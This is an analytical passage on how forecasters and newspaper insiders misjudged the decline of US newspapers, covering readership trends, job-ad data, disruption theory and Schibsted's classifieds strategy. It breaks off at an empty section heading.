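Meyer attributed the decline after 1990 to the internet, but that can't be the whole explanation. Few homes were online until the second half of the 1990s, yet daily readership fell by 1.6 percentage points a year that decade, faster than the 1.1 points a year between 2000 and 2016.

The line has held up well as a forecast of readership. A straight line from 69% in 1972 to zero in April 2043 passes through about 22% in 2021, close to the 21% found in that year's survey. The comparison is rough, because the 2021 survey relied mostly on online questionnaires and earlier ones on interviews. But the line was a poor guide to the newspaper business, because advertising revenue fell by about four fifths between 2000 and 2021, while daily readership fell by about two fifths.

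Meyer had described in advance how this might happen. His "tipping point" would come when so many readers had left that a critical mass of advertisers decided a newspaper was no longer worth supporting. Farhi, a *Washington Post* reporter, discussed the idea in the full article reprinted by Newswatch. He thought pessimists were wrong to assume that trends continue forever. He expected newspapers might settle at a core of loyal, well-off readers, and noted that they still made about 23 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue. Farhi thought readership would probably level off, while Meyer feared it would collapse. Readership did level off, at about 20%, but not until about 2016. Advertising began its long decline in 2006, the year after Farhi's article. The tipping point was Meyer's best forecast, but far fewer people quoted it, perhaps because it had no date.

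### The deadlines of 2008 and 2009

Predictions multiplied when the recession hit. Edge (2014) collected many of them in *Greatly Exaggerated*, which argues that the death of newspapers was a myth. The table lists the most specific ones.

| Forecaster | Words | Deadline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Ballmer, Microsoft, 2008 | "There will be no newspapers, no magazines that are delivered in paper form" | 2018 | Wrong |
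| Fitch, credit rating agency, 2008 | "several cities could go without a daily print newspaper by 2010" | 2010 | No large city did |
| Douglas McIntyre, on *Time*'s website, March 2009 | "eight of the nation's 50 largest daily newspapers could cease publication" | September 2010 | None of the ten papers on his list had closed by 2014 |
| Michael Wolff, *Vanity Fair* columnist, about 2009 | "80 percent of newspapers will be gone" | 18 months later | Wrong. About 1,350 dailies remained in early 2012, down from 1,400 five years earlier |
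| Alan Jacobson, newspaper designer, about 2009 | "In less than 10 years, no newspapers will be printed" | About 2019 | Wrong |

Fitch and McIntyre said only that these things "could" happen, so their forecasts are harder to fault than Wolff's. But Fitch's analyst Mike Simonton went further in the *New York Times*, saying that all cities with two newspapers would have one by the end of 2010, and that cities with one would start to have none. The first part was wrong, since Chicago, Detroit and Philadelphia still had two dailies in 2014. The papers that did close, in Cincinnati, Albuquerque, Denver and Seattle, were all the weaker of two in their city, and such papers had been closing for decades. Their closures were poor evidence about monopoly papers, which had no local rival to take their advertisers.

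The forecasters also mistook the failure of newspaper companies for the failure of newspapers. Tribune and several other chains went bankrupt because they could not repay their debts, but their papers kept publishing. Edge read the annual reports of all 16 publicly traded newspaper companies in the United States and Canada from 2006 onwards and found no annual operating loss. The huge losses in the headlines were mostly write-downs, which record that a business is worth less than its owner paid and use no cash that year. Companies stayed profitable by laying people off, and by 2013 most had margins of 10% to 15%.

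The forecasts could push owners into mistakes, as in New Orleans. In 2012 Advance Publications cut the *Times-Picayune*, then profitable, to three printed editions a week because it expected the future to be online. The *Advocate* of Baton Rouge started a daily New Orleans edition and soon had more than 20,000 subscribers there. Advance launched a tabloid in 2013 for the days without a printed *Times-Picayune* and restored another day's delivery in 2014.

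Edge was right about the deadlines. His forecast that newspapers would keep publishing profitably for years has been true of many, but others have since closed.

Jeffrey Cole, who ran a research centre on digital media at the University of Southern California, had given newspapers 20 to 25 years, one of the longer forecasts. In December 2011 his centre said most printed papers would be gone in about five years. By then the worst of the crash had passed, and advertising was falling about 7% a year, compared with 27% earlier. Five years after that forecast, nearly all the dailies were still printing.

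### Dawson's timeline

In October 2010 the Australian futurist Ross Dawson published *Newspaper extinction timeline*, a one-page chart predicting the year in which newspapers "in their current form" would become "insignificant" in each of more than 50 countries. The United States came first, in 2017, followed by Britain and Iceland in 2019 and Canada and Norway in 2020. Dates for the rest of the world extended to 2040 and later. In the notes, Dawson called the dates "best estimates given current trends" and explained that becoming insignificant did not mean that news on paper would disappear. Few people noticed this explanation, perhaps because the title used the word "extinction".

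The notes gave no number for "insignificant", but Dawson (2017), in *Review of the Newspaper Extinction Timeline*, defined it as less than 2.5% of total advertising revenue. Axios' *By the numbers* (2018) put newspapers' 2017 advertising revenue at $16.5 billion, and Media Confidential's *Newspaper Circulation Declines Continue* (2018) put the digital share at 31%, which leaves about $11.4 billion for print. Estimates of all US advertising that year are around $200 billion, so print's share was nearly 6%. Under the NAA's narrower definition of newspaper revenue, which was in use when Dawson made the forecast, the share would be closer to 5%, still twice his limit.

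The trend he cited did not lead to 2017 either. Print advertising would have had to fall about 20% a year, from $22.8 billion in 2010 to $5 billion in 2017, to reach 2.5% of $200 billion. It had fallen 14% a year between 2005 and 2010, which included the worst crash in the industry's history.

By his own test, however, Dawson was at most five years early. Newspapers earned $9.8 billion from advertising in 2022. Even if the digital share had not grown since 2017, print would have earned less than $7 billion of that, or under 2.5% of total US advertising spending, which was above $300 billion.

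In his review Dawson called the US forecast "definitely wrong" and said the earliest dates were too aggressive. He thought many of the later dates were too late, since newspaper advertising in China had reportedly dropped 40% in a year and phones were spreading quickly in the Gulf states. He also said that he did not believe in predictions and had named dates to provoke executives into acting. His firm sold strategy workshops to media companies, so he had a commercial reason to provoke them as well. It is hard to tell which dates were his best estimates and which he had brought forward for effect.

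Earl Wilkinson, who ran an international association of news publishers, thought Dawson's provocative dates were useful. He suggested that managers start from the year Dawson gave for their country and work backwards to what they had to do before then. But Dawson heard of a South African media company that used its country's date, 2037, as a reason not to hurry.

### No agreed test of death

Dawson could admit that he was wrong because he had defined what would count as the end of newspapers. Most of the others never did, and the date varies by decades depending on the definition.

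| Test | When US newspapers met it |
| --- | --- |
| Advertising revenue half its 2000 level | 2011, or 2013 on the wider definition |
| Print below 2.5% of all advertising | By 2022 |
| A large city without a printed daily | The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* stopped printing at the end of 2025 |
| No daily readers | Not met. 21% of adults in 2021 |
| No newspapers | Not met. About 5,400 in 2026 |

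Even a numerical test leaves room for argument. In 2008, 46% of Americans told pollsters they read a newspaper regularly, but only 34% had read one the day before, according to a comment submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2010). Advertising totals are just as debatable. *News by the ton*, by the technology analyst Benedict Evans, gives the example of an estate agent who stops paying for an insert in the local paper and spends the money on a website and on fees to a property portal such as Zillow. The newspaper has lost the whole sum, but some of it may no longer be counted as advertising. Print's share of all the money businesses spend to find customers would be smaller than its share of advertising, and would have fallen below 2.5% sooner.

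People still predict when newspapers will end. The media scholar Andrey Mir, author of a 2020 book on the death of newspapers, expects the industry to end in the late 2030s, according to an interview with Gurri. He bases this on the ageing of newspaper readers, which the General Social Survey confirms. In 2016, 38% of Americans older than the baby boomers read a paper every day, compared with 10% of millennials, then aged 22 to 39.

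## The warning signs and when each could be seen

Philip Meyer and Andrey Mir both based their forecasts on readership, the first of the industry's warning signs to appear. Signs in prices, staffing and job advertising followed before revenue began its lasting fall in 2006. The industry or government statisticians published most of the figures at the time. But each sign had an innocent explanation that a publisher could reasonably believe, sometimes for decades, so the most important date for each is when that explanation stopped being believable.

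### Copies and readers

In Barthel's series, weekday circulation stayed between 60.7 million and 63.3 million copies from 1970 to 1990. But the number of households kept growing, from 73 million in 1976 to more than 118 million in 2009, according to the audience research company Nielsen. Newspapers therefore sold about 84 copies for every 100 households in 1976 and 39 in 2009. If households grew steadily in between, the figure for 1990 was about 68, almost a fifth lower than in 1976.

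By 1991, anyone could have found out that the number of newspaper copies per household was falling. Hoenisch (1991), a student writing a forecast for a university course, reported in *The Future of American Newspapers* that it had been falling since about 1950.

Newspaper copies per household fell roughly 15% in the 1980s, and there were two innocent explanations. The first was that households were shrinking, from an average of 2.76 people in 1980 to 2.59 in 1990, but that 6% drop explains less than half of the fall. The second was that the weaker papers were closing. Most of the circulation lost in the 1980s came from afternoon papers, and the surviving papers were financially robust, according to Pew Research Center's *State of the News Media 2004*. The U.S. Census Bureau counted 1,748 dailies in 1970 and 1,611 in 1990. The owner of the last paper in a city could reasonably see those closures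 as good news, especially since Sunday circulation grew from 49 million to 63 million over the same 20 years.

Surveys by age were more alarming. Hoenisch cited a 1990 Times Mirror poll in which 24% of people under 35 had read a paper the day before, down from 67% in 1965. Another survey put readership among 18- to 24-year-olds at 71% in 1967 and 57% in 1987. The two surveys' figures are so far apart that they must have asked different questions, but both showed a large fall.

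Publishers could hope that young people would take up newspapers when they settled down. Studies for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that people formed the habit in their early twenties and before 30, but another study found that few acquired it after 18. In the General Social Survey, the share of all adults who read a paper every day fell from 53% to 37% during the 1990s, which suggests that the young adults of 1990 did not become daily readers in large numbers.

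So the innocent explanation no longer held by about 2000. Even then, readership figures suggested only a slow decline, because each generation takes decades to replace the one before it. Circulation fell 14% in the 15 years to 2005, but advertising fell 44% in the three years after 2006. Hoenisch, who read the signs correctly in 1991, concluded that newspapers would probably keep prospering well into the 21st century, though less than in their boom years.

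### Prices, classified ads and newsroom jobs

Advertising revenue is the amount of space sold multiplied by its average price, and publishers reported the total more prominently than its parts. Large metropolitan papers sold about 8% less space in 1991 than in 1980, while the industry's advertising revenue rose to about 2.05 times its 1980 level. If volume fell by 8% at all papers, the average price must have risen by about 123% (2.05 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 2.23). Consumer prices rose about 65%, so advertisers would have been paying about a third more per inch after inflation.

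A publisher could take this as proof that advertisers valued newspapers highly. The lost volume also had temporary causes. John Morton, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Suicide of the Newspaper*, blamed the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, which had cut the advertising budgets of several department store chains, and then the 1990 recession. But his figures for the publicly owned companies suggest that trouble began before the recession. According to Morton, their operating margin fell from 20.3% in 1985 to 17.6% in 1989, when their revenue was at its peak. Profit was growing more slowly than sales, even with rapid price rises.

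Morton also showed that newspapers had come to depend on classified advertising, which grew from about 30% of advertising revenue in the early 1980s to more than 40% just before the recession. He rightly called this an extraordinary success, and said it had masked the loss of local retail advertising to direct mail. He correctly expected the end of the recession to help. Dependence on classified was dangerous only if something could take the ads away for good, so this sign meant little until people also understood what a searchable database could do.

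A monthly index of help-wanted ads could have warned publishers that volume was falling in their most profitable category. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, compiled it by counting the ads in one major newspaper in each of 51 cities. Valletta (2005), in *Help-Wanted Advertising and Job Vacancies*, a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, points out that the index's peaks rose until the late 1980s and then fell. In 2000, after nearly ten years of economic growth, newspapers earned a record $8.7 billion from job ads, but the big papers in the index ran fewer of them than in the late 1980s. Since the index left out suburban papers, a publisher could still suppose that the ads had moved there.

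Newsroom employment was a less useful early sign. It peaked at 56,900 in 1990, as Meyer found, but it was still 56,400 in 2001 and 54,100 in 2005, according to AJR, so nobody could have recognised the peak for years. In the mid-1990s the columnist Richard Harwood attributed the cuts to papers trimming back after a "hiring binge" that began in the late 1970s, according to The Wilson Quarterly. The journalist Alex Jones blamed executives for underfunding their papers to raise profits. Either explanation could have been true without any lasting loss of demand.

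### Job ads after the 2001 recession

Newspaper job ads fall in a recession whether or not the internet is taking them, because employers hire less. Only a recovery in hiring shows whether the decline was cyclical or structural. After a cyclical decline, newspapers go back to running as many ads per vacancy as before, whereas after a structural one they run many fewer.

Before 2001 this was hard to test, because economists measured vacancies by counting newspaper ads. In December 2000 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began asking about 16,000 employers each month how many jobs they were trying to fill, which provided a measure of vacancies that did not depend on newspapers.

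The table compares the NAA's figures for print job ads with the Bureau's yearly average of payroll jobs, taken from its revised series. The 2001 figure for job ads is calculated from HispanicAd's report that they fell 23.1% in 2002.

| Year | Newspaper job ads | Payroll jobs | Job-ad revenue per payroll job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $8.7bn | 132.0m | $66 |
| 2001 | $5.7bn | 132.1m | $43 |
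| 2002 | $4.4bn | 130.6m | $34 |
| 2003 | $4.0bn | 130.3m | $31 |
| 2004 | $4.6bn | 131.8m | $35 |
| 2005 | $5.1bn | 134.0m | $38 |
| 2006 | $4.7bn | 136.4m | $34 |

Employers usually stop hiring before they lay people off, so the 2001 fall in newspaper job ads is better compared with job openings than with the number of jobs, which was flat. Between December 2000 and November 2001 the newspaper index fell 42% and the job openings rate fell 30%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job openings and the Help-Wanted Index* (2004). Newspapers were therefore running about 17% fewer ads per vacancy than eleven months earlier (0.58 / 0.70 = 0.83). The Bureau suggested that employers might be moving their ads online, but warned that its job openings survey had larger errors in its first year. Falling openings account for roughly 70% of the drop in the index, so Tim Landon's estimate that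 the internet and new competition caused about 20% of the 2001 downturn was reasonable.

In 2002 and 2003, the weak economy could still explain the fall in job ads. John Sturm of the NAA blamed the jobless recovery, saying in a release carried by WhatTheyThink that whether employers used newspapers, websites or a supermarket bulletin board, "there just weren't many jobs available". Hiring was indeed weak, but some analysts already thought that part of the loss was permanent. In August 2003 they estimated that online job sites had taken 13% to 15% of the market, and Karl Choi of Merrill Lynch said newspapers had "lost pricing power", according to Dow Jones/AP's *Job ads dwindle amid weak economy, competition*. That year Peter Zollman of the consultancy Classified Intelligence said print job ads would "probably never recover" to their earlier levels, according to Onrec. He was right, but publishers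 who doubted him could not check until hiring picked up.

Newspaper job ads grew 15% in 2004 as hiring picked up. Peter Appert of Goldman Sachs had predicted a return to growth that year, so the cyclical explanation seemed right. But job ads had fallen 54% from their peak and would have had to more than double to recover, which would have taken more than five years at 15% a year. In the third quarter, revenue at the three leading job sites rose 47%, three times as fast as newspapers' job ads, according to ClickZ's *Online Job Sites Overshadow Newspaper Classifieds*.

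A careful reader could first have told structural from cyclical decline in early 2005. The Bureau's comparison had appeared on 28 December 2004, and Valletta's letter of 21 January set job openings and the newspaper index both at 100 in December 2000. Job openings had edged up since the middle of 2003, while the newspaper index had been largely flat since late 2002 and was well below them. The NAA's figures for 2004 then showed job-ad revenue at 53% of its 2000 level, although the number of payroll jobs was within 0.2% of its 2000 level. Starting from 1999, a less exceptional year, barely changes the result, since job-ad revenue in 2004 was still only 57% of its 1999 level.

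Valletta (2005), in *Why Has the U.S. Beveridge Curve Shifted Back?*, put the comparison to a formal test that December. He fitted an equation to quarterly data from early 2001 to mid-2005:

job openings rate = a + b × newspaper job ads + c × time

Here "newspaper job ads" means the index divided by total employment. If the relationship between these ads and hiring had stayed the same, c would have been zero. Valletta found a statistically significant trend nationally and in all four regions, so the same level of newspaper job ads went with more vacancies as time passed. He extended the trend back to 1993 mainly because that year gave the most plausible vacancy figures, so the date is weak evidence of when the internet began to take ads.

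The NAA drew the opposite conclusion. When job ads grew 14.7% in the first quarter of 2005, James Conaghan said this "proves the ongoing appeal of print", according to CreativePro's *Print And Online Newspaper Advertising Up 3.6 Percent In Q1*. Publishers' own websites were recapturing some of the money, which was a better objection, but the amounts were too small to offset the losses. CareerBuilder, which Knight Ridder, Gannett and Tribune owned together, had revenue of $37 million in the second quarter of 2003, or about $150 million a year. Gannett alone had lost roughly $250 million a year in job ads since 2000, based on the figures in the Dow Jones/AP report.

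By 2006 the loss of newspaper job ads could be seen without an equation. Reuters' *US newspaper, Net help-wanted ads decline in April* (2006) reported that employment was 1.7% higher than a year before, while the index of newspaper help-wanted ads had dropped from 39 to 35. In June the index was 33, a 45-year low, according to Haver Analytics' *Help-Wanted Advertising Remained Low* (2006). It was 100 in 1987, when the country had about a quarter fewer jobs. Newsosaur's *Online tops newspaper job-ad sales* (2006) reported an estimate by the research firm Borrell Associates that employers spent more on online job ads than on newspaper ones for the first time that year. Even Borrell expected newspapers' job ads to grow nearly 6%, but they fell 7.5%.

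However, the test showed only what had happened to job ads, which were 11% of print advertising in 2005. Someone who predicted that newspapers would lose all of them would still have forecast a far smaller loss than the one that followed. Forecasting the rest depended on judging whether other advertisers would behave like employers, a risk Fine raised in 2005 for cars, property and general classifieds. Car ads were already following job ads, falling 3.4% in 2004 and 16% in the last quarter of 2005, even though Americans were still buying about 17 million new vehicles a year. The same test could not be applied to property ads until the housing boom ended.

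### Signs that pointed the wrong way

The most reassuring figure was the record $49.4 billion that newspapers earned from advertising in 2005. Consumer prices had risen about 13% since 2000, so newspapers would have needed about $55 billion to match their 2000 revenue in real terms. Nearly all the year's growth in print advertising came from classified ads. Job and property ads each rose by about $0.5 billion, while car ads fell by about $0.4 billion. Retail and national advertising together were flat. The growth depended on a housing boom and a partial rebound in job ads, which ended in 2006.

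The problem took even longer to show in total classified revenue. A CJR article noted that this total was slightly higher in 2006 than in 1994, even after inflation, and argued that newspapers had held their own against Craigslist. That is accurate for the total, but comparing 2006 with 1994 leaves out the rise and fall of job ads in between.

Online revenue grew 27% in 2004 and 31% in both 2005 and 2006. In the Newspaper Association of America's *Print And Online Newspaper Advertising Up 2.5 Percent In 2005*, Sturm said the 2005 figures showed that newspapers were "successfully monetizing the value of their Internet investments". But online brought in only 4% of advertising revenue that year. At that share, 30% online growth adds 1.2% to total advertising revenue, and a 1.3% fall in print revenue cancels it. Print revenue fell by slightly more than that in 2006.

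Rick Edmonds had done a similar calculation in early 2005, in Poynter's *An Online Rescue for Newpapers?*. He took a paper with $3 million of online revenue and $97 million from print, and assumed online revenue would grow by a third every year and print revenue by 4%. At those rates, online would not catch up with print until 2018. Edmonds doubted that either rate would last, and said newspapers might not have even five calm years in which to change. If the industry's online revenue had grown by a third every year from 2004, it would have reached about $27 billion in 2014. Pew Research Center puts the actual figure at $3.5 billion.

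Profit margins were also misleading. They averaged 22.9% in 2004, below the 26.6% of 2000 but still high, according to Fine's estimates in the Project for Excellence in Journalism's *The State of the News Media 2005* (2005), a yearly report by a research institute linked to Columbia University. Profits at public newspaper companies rose about 8% that year, roughly twice as fast as advertising. A company can do this for several years by raising prices and cutting staff, so margins were a poor guide to demand. The highest margin came in 2000, just before job ads fell 35%. Margins had also dropped below 13% in 1991 and then recovered, which gave investors reason to treat a decline as temporary.

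The NAA emphasized measures that made readership look stable. In May 2004 it stressed that newspapers in the 50 largest markets reached 78.6% of adults every week, according to Daily Research News' *Positive Signs for US Newspapers* (2004). On an average weekday, 53.4% read a paper, down from 54.1% six months earlier. Figures that MediaPost reproduced showed that the number of weekday readers in the same markets had grown 2% since 2000, to 78.3 million, but had risen 7% among people over 55 and fallen 4% among those aged 25 to 34. Paid circulation was also weaker than it looked. A Deutsche Bank study of 40 papers, cited by the Project for Excellence in Journalism, found that heavily discounted and other unconventional sales had more than doubled in two years, to 10.3% of the total.

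### How much warning each sign gave

The earliest signs were a slow loss of readers and a business that relied on raising its prices. Both had coexisted with rising revenue for decades, so they gave no useful date for the damage. The job-ad test gave only about a year's warning, but that was early enough to matter to McClatchy, which did not agree to buy Knight Ridder until March 2006.

The table gives the date when an outsider could have seen each sign in published figures, and the lead time from then until 2006, when the lasting fall in total advertising began.

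| Sign | First visible | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer copies sold per household | 1970 at the latest | 36 years or more |
| Far fewer young readers | 1990 | 16 years |
| Revenue rising through price while space sold fell | About 1991 | About 15 years |
| Growing dependence on classified, hiding weak retail | 1994 | 12 years |
| Fewer job ads at the 2000 peak than in the late 1980s | 2000 | 6 years |
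| Job ads not returning with hiring | Early 2005 | 1 year |
| Newsroom jobs clearly below their 1990 peak | 2005 | 1 year or less |
| Job ads falling while employment grew | Mid-2006 | None |
| Newspaper profits falling without a recession | Early 2007 | None, but two years before the worst year |

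## Why insiders discounted the signs

In the autumn of 2000, 54% of the people who ran the websites of the 100 largest US papers told Clark Gilbert, then an assistant professor at Harvard Business School, that the internet was a powerful or extremely powerful threat. Newspaper advertising did not reach its record until five years later. Online managers were more likely than their colleagues to see a threat, and their budgets depended on others agreeing. Still, the danger was known inside the industry. Some insiders failed to foresee how much newspapers would lose. Others foresaw much of it but did little, either because their companies couldn't act or because they thought acting was pointless.

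### Explanations for the bad forecasts

The failure of Viewtron, Knight Ridder's videotex service, explains some of newspaper insiders' calm in the late 1980s but little of it after that. Knight Ridder had lost the most on videotex, yet it went on to spend heavily on digital projects.

A better explanation is that advertising had recovered after every past recession, so past experience supported anyone who forecast a recovery in 2002. This explains most of the excess optimism about 2003 to 2005. It can't explain the optimism about 2007, because there was no recession for most of that year.

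Self-interest explains less than one might expect. If being a trade body had distorted the NAA's forecasts, they should have been well above everyone else's. Its forecast for 2001 was almost exactly the average of the seven. Its forecast for 2007 was higher than those of Ginocchio, Morton and Groves, but by less than 2 points, a small gap beside its 9-point miss. Brokerages and consultants had interests of their own, but eMarketer, which had no newspapers to sell, was also much too optimistic about 2012. The NAA's self-interest affected its choice of measures, such as weekly reach and total audience, more than its forecasts.

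Newspapers also lost readers gradually, which made the threat harder to see. The media economist Iris Chyi (2013), in *Trial and Error*, cites research showing that newspaper sales relative to population had fallen by 1% to 2% a year since 1950. At 1.5% a year, a paper loses more than half its reach over 50 years, but a publisher who holds the job for five years sees a loss of only about 7%. Job ads fell fast, but the housing boom hid that loss.

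### Why seeing a threat did not help

Gilbert worked on the newspaper study with Clayton Christensen, a Harvard colleague known for a theory of why successful companies fail. They spent two and a half years examining the internet ventures of 18 newspaper companies, whose names they disguised. They then collected data on the 100 largest metropolitan papers and interviewed 71 people, from chief executives to sales staff.

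Gilbert found that newspaper managers at first had sensible reasons to reject the web, since they saw hardly any money in it compared with print. Once executives feared it would hurt the newspaper, they paid for websites, but they ran them to defend the newspaper, with the same articles and sales methods. About half of the papers took more than 75% of their site's content straight from print.

Gilbert later named these two obstacles resource rigidity, a company's failure to change what it spends money on, and routine rigidity, its failure to change how it uses that money. In his account, a sense of threat overcomes resource rigidity but makes routine rigidity worse. This would explain how Knight Ridder could lose so much on digital operations and gain so little from them.

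His remedy was to separate the website from the newspaper. He compared separate and integrated sites, allowing for market size, the number of online staff, local internet use and launch date. Separate sites scored more than twice as high on his measure of innovation and had nearly four million more page views a month. Among the separate sites, those whose managers still judged everything by its effect on print did worse on both measures.

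These results are weak evidence about revenue. At the 1999 banner ad price of $5 per thousand views, four million page views a month with one ad each would have earned $20,000. The comparison also can't show that separation caused the difference, since bolder companies may have been more likely to separate their sites. Separation didn't guarantee anything new either, as the *Washington Post*'s early site showed.

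One of Gilbert's findings may have been falsely reassuring. He asked newspapers for their 25 largest print and 25 largest online advertisers. Only seven names matched out of a possible 200, which implies eight newspapers. He concluded that the web brought in new customers, which was true in 2000, but the print advertisers were about to leave, mostly for sites that newspapers did not own.

Later researchers repeated Gilbert's study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies. The results only partly matched his, according to ESCP Business School's summary, *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*. Managers who expected a loss freed up money only if they felt moderately in control of events, and managers who expected a gain also did so if they felt in control. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*,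 records the outcome as mixed. The finding about control may apply to newspapers. A monopoly publisher in 1997 probably felt too secure to hurry, and the executive who told Pew in 2012 that his company was going out of business felt no control at all.

### Christensen's theory and its limits

Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that well-run companies ignore a newcomer's cheaper, simpler product because their best customers don't want it and its market is tiny. The product then improves until their main customers switch, and by then the newcomer is too far ahead to catch. Christensen advised companies to enter early, distrust surveys of their existing customers and put the new business in a small independent unit.

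The theory fits the way newspapers compared small online revenues with large print ones. But the theory is about managers who overlook the newcomer, and newspaper managers had noticed it. According to Charman-Anderson's *Clay Christensen @RSAInnovate*, Christensen accepted that newspapers recognised the disruption and still could not adapt. Online classifieds don't fit the theory well either, because a searchable list of jobs was better for the main customers almost from the start. There was no long period in which only marginal customers wanted it.

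Chyi takes a more general objection from two critics, Erwin Danneels and Gerard Tellis. Christensen did not explain how he had chosen his cases, all of which supported him, and this is another example of hindsight selection. He also gave no test for telling in advance which technologies would displace their rivals. A publisher who believed Christensen's theory in 1997 would have known that he was in danger but not how soon the damage would come.

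The industry eventually paid for the advice. In September 2005 the American Press Institute, a training body for newspapers, and Innosight, a consulting firm that Christensen had founded and where Gilbert was a partner, began a project called Newspaper Next, at an estimated cost of $2 million. By early 2008 at least 4,000 executives had attended its day-long workshops. Gilbert complained in 2013 that surprisingly few companies had set up a separate business. Chyi makes the opposite complaint, that the project frightened publishers into neglecting print. Ignorance of the theory can't have been the problem after the workshops, though they came too late to save the job ads.

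### Schibsted

The Norwegian company Schibsted saw the same signs but acted differently. It started investing online in 1995 and continued through the dot-com crash (Ingram, 2007). Schibsted began as a publisher in 1839 and joined the Oslo stock exchange in 1992, according to Adevinta's *Our History*. Its newspapers included *Aftenposten*, an Oslo daily, and the tabloid *VG*.

Norwegian papers faced online competition early. In the mid to late 1990s the websites StepStone and Eiendomsnett took over much of the country's classified market, and the regional papers joined to start their own site, according to Wikipedia. Doctor (2012), in *Looking to Europe for news-industry innovation, Part 2*, reported that *Aftenposten*'s share of car classifieds fell from almost 100% to 20% in three years. Ken Doctor, a former vice president at Knight Ridder Digital, also knew the American industry. His dates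 come from Schibsted's managers, who were explaining a success, and he does not give the exact years of the fall. But a loss that fast is much harder to dismiss than one of 1% or 2% a year.

In 1999 Schibsted split its digital businesses from its newspapers. *Aftenposten* and four other regional papers founded the classifieds site Finn.no in 2000 (Aarli-Grøndalen 2024, *Polaris selger Finn-aksjer for 2,5 milliarder kroner*). Sverre Munck, a Schibsted executive, told Doctor that the company had decided "the Internet was made for classifieds and classifieds were made for Internet". Martin Nisenholtz of the *New York Times* and Donald Graham of the *Washington Post* said much the same in 1998 and 1999. Schibsted's forecast was no better than theirs, but its online managers had no responsibility for print classifieds, so they were free to take business from the newspapers, whereas Tim Landon,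 who ran the American companies' joint venture, had promised not to threaten print.

By 2010 online classifieds brought in 21% of Schibsted's revenue, and Doctor estimated that they produced 49% of its profit. Its newspapers earned 11% of their revenue from digital sources, only slightly more than the average newspaper. *VG*'s readership grew from about 1.4 million in 1998 to 2.1 million, in print and online together, by 2012, but its digital advertising did not make up for what it was losing in print. Newswatch's *While Others Struggle, Norwegian Newspaper Publisher Thrives on the Web* (2007) reported that *VG*'s weekday sales had already dropped from 344,000 to 316,000 in a single year, and that the classified sites were in effect subsidising the journalism.

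The subsidy did not last. In December 2023 Schibsted (2023) announced that it planned to sell its news business, with its stakes in other media companies, to its largest shareholder, the Tinius Trust. The price was 6.2 billion kroner, about a tenth of Schibsted's market value, according to GXpress' *How Schibsted will divide to conquer news, marketplaces* (2023). Schibsted (2024) completed the sale in June 2024. Two months earlier it had agreed to buy the last 9.99% of Finn, a Norwegian classifieds site, from Polaris Media, another newspaper group. It agreed to pay 2.5 billion kroner, which valued Finn at 25 billion, about four times as much as all of Schibsted's news business. The company that kept Finn now trades as Vend. Polaris sold its last shares in June 2026 at a price that valued Vend at about 52 billion kroner, according to figures in *Polaris Media selger seg ut av Vend* (Aarli-Grøndalen,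 2026).

### What differed in Norway

The Tinius Trust (2023) says its own stable ownership of nearly 30 years helped Schibsted adapt to digital change. The trust held about 26% of the shares and aimed at the company's long-term health, which may well have made it easier for Schibsted to keep spending after the dot-com crash. But the Sulzberger family firmly controlled the New York Times Company, as the Grahams did the Washington Post Company, and neither company built a classifieds site like Schibsted's Finn. Schibsted also had ordinary shareholders throughout.

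Market size probably mattered more. A classifieds site gets better as it gets more ads, so usually one wins, and Munck's colleagues had learned that second place was worth little. Five papers could agree on one site for all of Norway, but the United States had about 1,400 dailies, nearly all of them serving a single area. American companies formed joint ventures, but separate ones for jobs and for cars and homes, which left the general local ads to Craigslist. Some of these ventures did well. In 2014 Gannett bought out its partners in Classified Ventures, the owner of Cars.com, at a price that valued it at about $2.5 billion. It is therefore unfair to call Schibsted far-sighted and the Americans blind, though $2.5 billion is small compared with the $14.6 billion a year in classified revenue that US newspapers had lost by 2011.

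Schibsted's rivals in Norway, StepStone and Eiendomsnett, were also easier to beat than Craigslist because they needed to charge somebody. Doctor explains that Schibsted usually built a site until it dominated its market and then raised prices, which works only if no credible competitor offers the same service free. Craigslist offered it free in one American city after another and seemed in no hurry to make money.

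Luck also helped Finn. It opened in March 2000, when internet shares peaked, so rivals that depended on investors probably ran short of money just as it was getting started. People also chose Schibsted as an example because it succeeded. Doctor lists Fish4, a venture of British newspapers, among those that saw the same opening, but it was far less successful than Finn.

Amedia, another Norwegian group, offers a rough check on how much Finn helped newspapers, because it owned no part of Finn when Polaris sold its stake. *Amedia økte inntektene til fem milliarder kroner* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that in 2025 the group made 593 million kroner before interest, tax and depreciation on revenue of about five billion, and that its digital subscriptions were growing while print shrank. Some of that came from a Danish company it had bought. Even so, Norwegian newspapers could evidently stay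 profitable without a classifieds site, which suggests that Norway was an easier market for them.

### The case for taking the profits

The insiders who did nothing may have been right. Tony Ridder thinks no decision could have saved Knight Ridder. On this view, a newspaper was a profitable business with a limited life, and the best plan was to collect the profits while they lasted. Chyi cites profit margins of 25% to 35% for the 1990s.

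A publisher could have had sound financial reasons not to invest in online classifieds. Suppose it could spend $5 million a year for five years on a site that would be worth $100 million at the end if it won its market and nothing if it lost. At a required return of 9%, the spending has a present value of about $19 million and the prize $65 million, so the investment is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 30%. Since one site usually wins each market, most publishers had worse odds than that.

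Schibsted's history also supports the argument. Its classifieds strategy was about the best move available, and its owners did very well from it, but print kept shrinking and the company sold its newspapers. It is hard to see how any strategy would have saved print advertising.

But a publisher could have taken the profits and also bought a cheap stake in a rival. Polaris invested 5 million kroner in Finn. Before the 2024 sale it had received close to 1 billion from dividends and earlier share sales, according to Polaris Media (2024), and in all it got back about 700 times its money. That result is extreme, and Knight Ridder's partners in CareerBuilder had less luck with a similar bet. Still, a stake as small as Polaris's doesn't need a 30% chance of success to be worth buying.

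The argument also doesn't describe what most executives were doing. Thomson sold its papers in 2000 and Pulitzer's owners sold in 2005, which fits the theory whatever their reasons. But McClatchy, Lee, Tribune's new owners and Dean Singleton all bought papers, and people who expect an industry to shrink don't borrow to buy more of it. The private companies that Ginocchio surveyed were also still expecting growth. Some insiders harvested on purpose, but more of them collected high profits and expected those profits to continue.

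### Whether going online was the mistake

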